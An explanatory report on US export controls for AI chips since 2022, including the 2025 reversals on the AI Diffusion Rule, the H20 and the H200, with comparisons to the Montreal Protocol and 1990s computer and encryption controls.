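# US reversals on AI chip exports since 2025, compared with the Montreal Protocol

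## How AI chip exports and ozone-depleting substances are controlled

AI chips are processors designed for the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The United States has required licences to export the most powerful of them to China since October 2022, and in 2025 it changed course three times. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January. By late July, Fortune (2025) reported, it was signalling that it might allow sales to China of the H20, for which it had imposed a licence requirement in April. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built the H20 to comply with US limits on China. In December President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the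 United States.

US limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer have been steadier than US controls on AI chip exports. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on those chemicals, and has mostly tightened its limits since then under presidents of both parties. Both policies restrict the supply of a good, but differences in how they work partly explain why one has been more stable.

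### Why governments can control AI chips

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, whereas an ordinary computer processor handles a few tasks very quickly, one after another. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, which Nvidia first sold for computer games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

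Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia and its smaller US rival AMD design most of those on general sale, and both rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their most advanced products. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Only a handful of firms make this memory, including Nvidia's supplier SK Hynix of South Korea. ABC News reported in December 2026 that this memory was in short supply and that manufacturers were moving production away from consumer electronics to keep up with demand from AI. A government with influence over these firms can affect the whole market, because buyers they turn away have few alternatives. Software is much harder to control this way because anyone with a copy can make another.

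The US foreign direct product rule extends export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss many AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

### How the United States controls exports

The legal basis for US controls on chip exports is the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018. It authorises controls on exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The act leaves most of the detail to the executive branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which products to list, writes the rules and enforces them. BIS also has a commercial purpose. In a press release about its November 2026 chip rule, it included "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership"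 in its mission (BIS, 2026). That aim can conflict with export control when an American company wants to sell to a rival country.

An export licence is government permission for a particular export that would otherwise be illegal. BIS can require one because of the product, the destination, the buyer or the intended use. For AI chips, the location of the buyer's headquarters matters as well as the place of delivery. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if the company itself is outside China, and that this requirement has applied since November 2023.

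How easily an exporter can get a licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application against stated conditions. BIS applied a presumption of denial to advanced AI chips for China in October 2023, while most other destinations on its list received a presumption of approval. In January 2026 it moved the H200 and comparable chips, which still needed a licence, to case-by-case review, on conditions that included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

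Most US agencies must propose a regulation, invite comments and allow time before it takes effect. The 2018 act exempts export controls from these steps. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which binds companies at once or soon after publication, then collects comments and decides whether to revise it. BIS issued the first controls on AI chips this way in October 2022, received 43 comments and published a revised version a year later.

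Some of those comments were complaints about the procedure. Companies argued that earlier consultation would have prevented unintended consequences, and one commenter thought BIS had not been ready to advise the public on its own rule. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile components for supercomputers. This is a good argument for tightening a control quickly. It is weaker when BIS loosens one, since buyers have no reason to stockpile beforehand, but the exemption covers both cases. BIS made the January 2026 change for the H200 through a final rule that took effect the day it was published, with no comment period.

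BIS can also impose a licence requirement for certain products, customers or destinations without publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. According to the law firm Venable (2024), the letter specifies the items and the review policy, which can range from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. A company that goes ahead without the licence breaks the export regulations, just as it would by ignoring a published rule. The government notified Nvidia directly of the April 2025 restriction on the H20, and Nvidia disclosed it in a securities filing.

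### How the rules measure a chip

The chip rules need a way to tell an AI chip from an ordinary one, and a powerful AI chip from a weak one. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in running a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' data sheets already include this doubling, so in practice one can multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers.

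Bit length is the amount of memory each number takes up. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from gaining or losing by its choice of number format. When formats give different results, the highest counts.

In its October 2023 rule, BIS set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. BIS also set lower TPP thresholds for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a buyer could combine many of these chips to match a larger one. The controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

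The H20 fits closely beneath these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, a trade press report:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP is just under 2,400, which is half of 4,800. It is still above 1,600, so the chip also needs a performance density below 3.2, which at this TPP means an area of more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia met this condition by using its large Hopper-generation die, about 814 square millimetres, and leaving much of it switched off. Wccftech reported that only 78 of its 144 processing blocks were active. The resulting density is about 2.9.

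For the H200, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. A footnote in the data sheet that Nvidia (2023) issued for the chip explains that this figure is "with sparsity". Sparsity is a technique that doubles the peak speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, and BIS does not count the gain. Without it the speed is about 990 trillion:

990 × 16 = 15,840

The H200 has more than three times the threshold TPP and nearly seven times that of the H20. The treatment of sparsity mattered in January 2026, when BIS opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000. At its advertised speed, which assumes sparsity, the H200 would have had a TPP of more than 31,000 and exceeded that limit.

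| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16 bits, without sparsity | 148 trillion | about 990 trillion |
| TPP | about 2,370 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second |

The last row shows a weakness of TPP, which does not account for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a finished AI model can produce answers. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running models than its TPP suggests. The April 2025 notice to Nvidia accounted for this by covering the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its speed of connection to other chips, or a combination of the two. In January 2026 BIS set a memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second alongside the one on TPP.

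### What the Montreal Protocol limits

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It limits how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and consume. The original list contained five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. The treaty defines a country's production as the amount it makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what its factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a country that produces 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Later use of the chemicals doesn't count, so a family that keeps an old refrigerator running adds nothing to the total. The treaty also weights each chemical by the damage it does to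 ozone, so a tonne of halon-1301 counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

The limits follow a phase-out schedule, which sets dates by which countries must cut production and consumption to a given share of a baseline, usually ending at zero. The 1987 text required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and the parties later replaced this with a full phase-out. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less damaging family that replaced many CFCs, developed countries had to cut consumption by 35% by 2004, 75% by 2010, 90% by 2015 and 99.5% by 2020, and must end the remaining servicing uses by 2030. Developing countries have later deadlines. The parties can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical through an adjustment, which binds all of them without new ratification. To add a new family, they need an amendment, which each country must ratify. They did this in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons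 (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not deplete ozone. Each government enforces the limits at home. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency issues companies allowances for the amounts they may produce or import.

### Supply-side control and durability

The Montreal Protocol and the US chip rules are both supply-side controls, meaning that they limit the making or selling of a good rather than its use. The treaty restricts production and aims to bring most of the listed chemicals down to zero worldwide. The chip rules restrict only which foreign buyers can have the chips, so Nvidia may have as many H200s made as TSMC can supply and sell them freely to American customers. Chip controls that succeed therefore leave a large and growing industry with a lasting incentive to sell to the customers it has lost.

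Remote access makes it harder to separate the supply of chips from their use, because customers can use chips over a network without possessing them. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. The interim final rule of November 2026 addressed this by controlling the sale of the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

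Durability means how well a control keeps its force when governments, prices and interests change. It is separate from strictness, since a mild limit can outlast a severe one by decades. A control can also lose its force while its text survives. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for a year and a half after the government abandoned it, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it and noted that it had "never been enforced". The H200 is a subtler case, because the licence requirement stayed in place while the policy for reviewing applications changed.

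The verdict also depends on the period studied. Morrison Foerster saw a clear long-term expansion of US chip controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The main decisions of 2025, however, left policy looser than it was at the start of that year. The longer period is probably the better guide to where US policy is heading, but a Chinese company that can buy H200s for even one year keeps the chips after the policy changes again.

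## US export controls on computers, from the Cold War to 2024

The United States repeatedly loosened its controls on computer exports between 1990 and the early 2000s. In October 2022 it began tightening controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it continued to do so over the next two years. Controls on computing were therefore not stable before 2025, although policy had usually moved in one direction for years at a time.

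### CoCom and its shrinking list

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran joint export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. They also applied the controls to China. By 1991 CoCom had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept a common list of restricted goods, and CoCom could stop a member from making a sale. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, cites the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after the bloc collapsed as proof of CoCom's impact. Central planning probably explains some of that backwardness too.

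In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush proposed removing 30 of the 120 categories on CoCom's industrial list and narrowing another 13. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1990) described the aim as "higher fences around fewer goods". The proposal would free computers with a processing rate of up to 275 megabits per second, half the existing limit for China, for export to all destinations. Most ordinary personal computers were below that rate.

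CoCom cut its list by a third in June 1990 and by half in May 1991, which left about a third of the original. The second cut ended controls on most of the computers that the United States exported. Fitzwater (1991) said CoCom made this cut because the strategic situation had changed and because some technologies had spread so widely that the old lists were becoming obsolete.

These reasons imply different things about durability. Once ordinary products exceed a limit, it no longer restricts access to anything scarce, so raising it gives up little. A government that lifts a limit while it still works has changed its policy, usually because it sees less danger or wants more trade. Both reasons applied in 1990, when personal computers were on sale around the world and the Warsaw Pact was breaking up.

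CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members could not agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to license and may sell a product that another member has refused to sell.

### Rising speed limits for computers

In the 1990s the United States measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export computers above a set limit. Presidents revised this limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress. The table gives the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

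| Year of change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Faster ordinary computers explain much of this rise. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1994 limit, an exporter would have needed a licence to send one of these to Shanghai.

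As part of the 1996 change, President Bill Clinton's administration also sorted countries into four tiers by risk and put China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the third. For these countries it set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for everyone else, and it left exporters to work out which kind of buyer they had. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's earlier *Export Controls* report.

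Some exporters made mistakes or made little effort to comply. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence, according to the GAO summary in LegiStorm's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. McLoughlin and Fergusson described a Sun Microsystems machine that ended up at a Chinese military research institute after a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold it there. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiations.

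Congress responded with the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of these agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check on the computers after delivery.

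The act also required the president to notify Congress before relaxing these rules. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the president had to send a report to four congressional committees. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, every significant military use for them, and the effect on national security, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. The new threshold could take effect only after six months. Congress cut this wait to 60 days in October 2000. The wait for removing a country from the third tier was 120 days.

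The notice requirement slowed the relaxation of controls but did not stop it. In February 2000, for example, Clinton announced a higher notification threshold, but it did not take effect until August. By January 2001 he wanted to end the computer controls altogether but kept them because the act required it. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. However, Congress had let the president set the speed limit, which determined how many computers the controls covered.

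Presidents sometimes raised the limit before computers at the new level were widely available. In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised it from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, on the grounds that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. That prediction came from the computer industry, which had also asked for the increase. GAO contacted the ten companies that the administration said would make the servers and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was producing one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them.

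The State Department replied that the controls no longer worked because countries could link smaller computers into clusters. Two years earlier, GAO's *Export Controls* report on the 2000 changes had criticised the Clinton administration for ignoring clusters that were already faster than the new limits. But a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine, and GAO noted that some countries of concern had struggled to build computers in the newly permitted range. The 2002 increase therefore seems to have come at least a year before the old limit was obsolete, which makes it partly a choice to favour exports.

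MTOPS was also technically weak because it ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory and how well its processors were connected. TPP, the current measure of AI chips, partly shares this fault. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure, in weighted teraflops, which the United States later used for its own limit. That limit was still rising after the government began to restrict AI chips. A commenter on the October 2022 chip rule told BIS that the limit would soon rise from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops.

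### Encryption controls, 1996 to 2000

The government also relaxed its controls on encryption in these years. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In November 1996 Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.

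A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and an attacker with a fast enough computer can try them all. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found such a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Later that year the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies, after a technical review, to export retail products with keys of any length to all but a few countries.

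Obsolescence played a part, because faster computers had made 56-bit encryption too weak for many customers. The government could have kept a limit and allowed slightly longer keys, as it did with computers. It dropped the limit for most products because foreign companies already sold strong encryption and American software firms were pressing to compete with them. The United States has not brought back a general limit on key length.

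### The October 2022 rule and the A800

The United States started restricting AI chips in August 2022, when it told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their most advanced data-centre chips, including Nvidia's A100, to China. Nvidia expected this to put $400 million in quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023). On 7 October, BIS issued a general rule under which officials would normally refuse applications to sell these chips to China. BIS said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. The rule also restricted advanced chipmaking equipment, because China could otherwise make the chips it could no longer buy.

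The rule reflected a new aim. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". BIS later confirmed that the October 2022 controls were consistent with this policy. In the 1990s presidents had raised the speed limit as computers improved, so foreign buyers stayed a few years behind. If BIS kept its limit for AI chips fixed, Chinese buyers would fall further behind with each new generation.

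The rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep sharing their results. If the connections are slow, the processors spend more of their time waiting.

Nvidia could therefore comply by reducing either figure, and it reduced the connection speed. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a product of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. The A800, which Nvidia offered for China, exchanges data at 400. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported a month after the rule that Chinese websites were already advertising servers containing the chip. An analyst who reviewed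 the A800's specifications at Reuters' request called it a repackaged A100.

Nvidia did the same with the A100's successor, the H100, and called the Chinese version the H800. One version of the H800 had half the connection speed of its American equivalent, according to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site. The slower connections hampered the training of large models, but each chip could still calculate at full speed. Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

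### The October 2023 rule and the H20

BIS revised its rule in October 2023 after learning that chips the rule did not cover were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It removed the condition on connection speed, so all chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2023) listed both among the affected products, along with the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games.

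The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to anticipate the next way around the rule by adding lower limits for chips with a high performance density. For some chips just below the main limit, exporters had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the updates would close loopholes and ensure that the controls "remain durable".

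Some Chinese companies had also got around the controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and others by using restricted chips in foreign data centres. BIS addressed the purchases through subsidiaries with the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, to make it harder to pass chips on to China. It only asked for comments on rented computing power, so Chinese companies could continue to use chips that someone else owned.

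The new limits were due to take effect in November, but the government applied them to Nvidia in October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This left the company little time to ship the A800 and H800 before the deadline.

On 9 November, just over three weeks after BIS announced the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) of SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia already had samples of three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. They expected mass production within a month. But Nvidia delayed the H20, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* put the start of its mass production in the second quarter of 2024.

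Nvidia had cut connection speed to make the A800, but for the H20 it cut computing power instead. The H20 had far less computing power than the H100, which brought its TPP below the new limits. BIS no longer tested connection speed, so Nvidia kept it at the full 900 gigabytes per second. Patel and colleagues found that one of the three new chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models.

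Most of this advantage comes from the H20's memory, which supplies 4.0 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. The 2023 rule therefore limited China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run them. BIS had designed it mainly around training, which was then the larger concern. But once BIS had published the exact thresholds, Nvidia's engineers knew what they could still build. The speed of Nvidia's response suggests that a limit on individual chip features will not stay effective for long unless officials keep revising it.

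### The December 2024 rule on memory and chipmaking equipment

The next major rule targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. On 2 December 2024 BIS required licences to export high-bandwidth memory to China. The threshold was low enough to cover every type then in production, and BIS used the foreign direct product rule to include memory from South Korea. Chinese chip designers such as Huawei depended on this memory because no Chinese company could yet mass-produce recent versions. BIS also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to its controls, and 140 more companies and organisations to the Entity List, which names buyers that need special licences.

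The memory rule did not stop sales of the H20. When a manufacturer had packaged memory with a processor, BIS judged the product by the processor, and the H20's processor was slow enough to pass. A Chinese company could therefore buy 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory inside an H20 but could not buy the same memory separately for a Chinese chip. The government closed this gap only when it restricted the H20 in April 2025.

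Chinese companies also had warning of the memory controls. The think tank IFP reported in *The H20 Problem* that the plans leaked nearly six months before BIS enacted them, which gave Huawei time to prepare. When BIS defended its October 2022 rule, it had argued that delaying the rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

Huawei had also got around the controls on processors. According to IFP, it used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits, from TSMC. With enough memory, it could turn them into finished AI chips. In January 2025 BIS told chip manufacturers to check more carefully who their customers were, and that same week published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world.

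## The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 and abandoned in May

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. BIS set it out in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which it issued a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

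Earlier chip rules had tried to keep even small numbers of AI chips out of China and other countries of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule also limited how many could go to countries the United States did not regard as adversaries. BIS was worried about the large clusters of chips that developers use to train the most advanced models.

### Three tiers of countries

The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, such as the H100 and H200, and to some smaller chips with very high performance density. The H20 was too slow to be covered. BIS divided countries into three groups, usually called tiers.

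| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners | No licence, on certain conditions | No licence, on certain conditions |
| Second | All other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial | Presumption of denial, with an exception for first-tier companies |
| Third | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

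The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments took measures against diversion, the passing of chips to excluded buyers. It also expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

A first-tier buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from other tiers without permission. It also had to promise not to rent those companies enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The first-tier exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where it had its data centre, so a Brazilian company could not use it for a site in Germany.

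BIS left its strict rules for the third tier unchanged, so the AI Diffusion Rule mostly affected the second tier, which included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### The national cap and the ways around it

Each second-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. The H100 has the same processing speed as the H200, so its TPP is also about 15,840:

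790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gave the same estimate of roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips. Otherwise every country had the same cap, so India could import no more than Malta.

Because the cap measured computing power, it allowed fewer chips of newer types. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have imported about 22,000 of them.

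Small orders did not need a licence. A buyer outside the third tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it had stayed within the limit. These orders did not count towards the national cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Another exception, for advanced compute manufacturing, let private companies outside the third tier receive chips to develop, produce or store them. BIS included it to protect supply chains that run through several countries.

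BIS also let data-centre operators apply for either of two versions of "validated end user" status. An operator with this status could import large numbers of chips without a licence for each sale, provided that it met security requirements.

The national version was open to companies from any country outside the third tier. A company had a separate allowance for each country in which it held the status. The allowance began at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and was to rise to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS estimated that a cluster of the permitted size would be about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Chips under this allowance did not count towards the national cap either, and several companies could hold the status in one country. By 2027 three such companies could have had the equivalent of 960,000 H100s in India, 19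 times the national cap of 50,000. The cap therefore mainly limited companies that BIS had not vetted.

The universal version let companies from the first tier build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They could place no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100s, for example, could have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the first tier, of which no more than 70,000 could be in Malaysia.

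### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first US export control on AI model weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to an input. A company with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission. It can also more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop the model from helping to make biological weapons.

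The rule controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the developers had published them. This control also applied to foreign models trained on chips subject to US controls. BIS chose a presumption of denial for most destinations because weights are easy to copy, and if a terrorist group obtained them, the United States could probably never get them back. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet, since BIS put no new restrictions on that access.

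BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights are published, because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal it. As open models improved, older closed models would therefore have become exempt without a new rule. BIS had similarly scheduled increases in the allowances for validated operators. In the 1990s, by contrast, presidents had to keep revising the speed limit for computers as those on the market exceeded it.

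### Arguments for and against the rule

BIS based much of its case for the rule on diversion. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already needed a licence, but a seller could overlook a Chinese parent, and BIS might never hear of the sale. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where large orders were going and who would use them.

BIS also wanted the largest training clusters to be in the United States and low-risk partner countries, where China would find it harder to steal a model or divert the chips. Other countries would be able to build clusters of the same size about a year later, which would give the government time to study the risks of each generation of models. The prospect of more chips would encourage companies in second-tier countries to improve their security.

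Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the limit for small orders, which smugglers could exploit. Ten shell companies willing to sign false certificates could each have ordered 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

Many other companies opposed the rule, and the research firm Kharon named Nvidia as the most notable critic. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness while doing nothing for security. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at the cloud company Oracle, argued that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Both companies had a lot to lose, because Nvidia sold chips in most of the countries with caps and Oracle had recently announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

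The warning about Chinese competitors was weak in the short term. Huawei still depended on TSMC's chip dies and foreign memory, so it could not have replaced Nvidia in dozens of countries in 2025. The warning was stronger over the longer term, because a government that expected to reach its cap had good reason to look for another supplier.

Allied governments objected to being placed in the second tier. The first tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although goods normally move freely within the EU's single market. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member whose chip imports were capped, also protested. BIS had treated many of these countries as possible routes for chips to reach China, and their governments took that as a judgement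 on their reliability.

The case for more oversight of chip exports has held up better than the case for caps. In November 2026 the Trump administration itself imposed licence requirements on Malaysia, Singapore and three other second-tier countries because of the risk of diversion. The caps depended on forecasting developers' chip needs up to three years ahead, and BIS applied the same figure to countries with very different economies and levels of risk.

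### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The department promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement, but did not say when the replacement would come or what would be in it (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*).

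BIS had given companies four months to prepare, which made the rule easier to abandon. The compliance date fell well into the next president's term, and no company had yet needed one of the new licences, so few businesses would lose anything if the rule disappeared. The administration also faced no waiting period like the one Congress had imposed on Clinton.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. US regulations forbid companies to use or deal in goods they know were made or supplied in violation of export controls. BIS warned that this could apply to Ascend chips because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology without the necessary licence.

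BIS seems to have softened its public description of this guidance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) summarised it as saying that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US controls. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May that BIS had then issued an updated press release. The version on the BIS website refers only to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

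The second document was a policy statement on training AI models. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* explained that the statement relied on catch-all controls, which apply when a company knows a buyer will use a product for a forbidden purpose, even if the product would not otherwise need a licence. BIS warned that these controls could cover chips used to train a model for a Chinese military intelligence service, or computing power rented for that purpose. The third document advised companies on detecting diversion, for example by checking whether a new customer's data centre could run the chips it had ordered.

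Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that exporters now had to carry out more checks. But the guidance did not replace the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. BIS was relying on sellers to notice suspicious customers, whereas under the rule officials would have examined many large orders themselves.

### Chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE

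President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. Nvidia said it would supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 Blackwell chips. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus, which would need about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing capacity.

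Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there.

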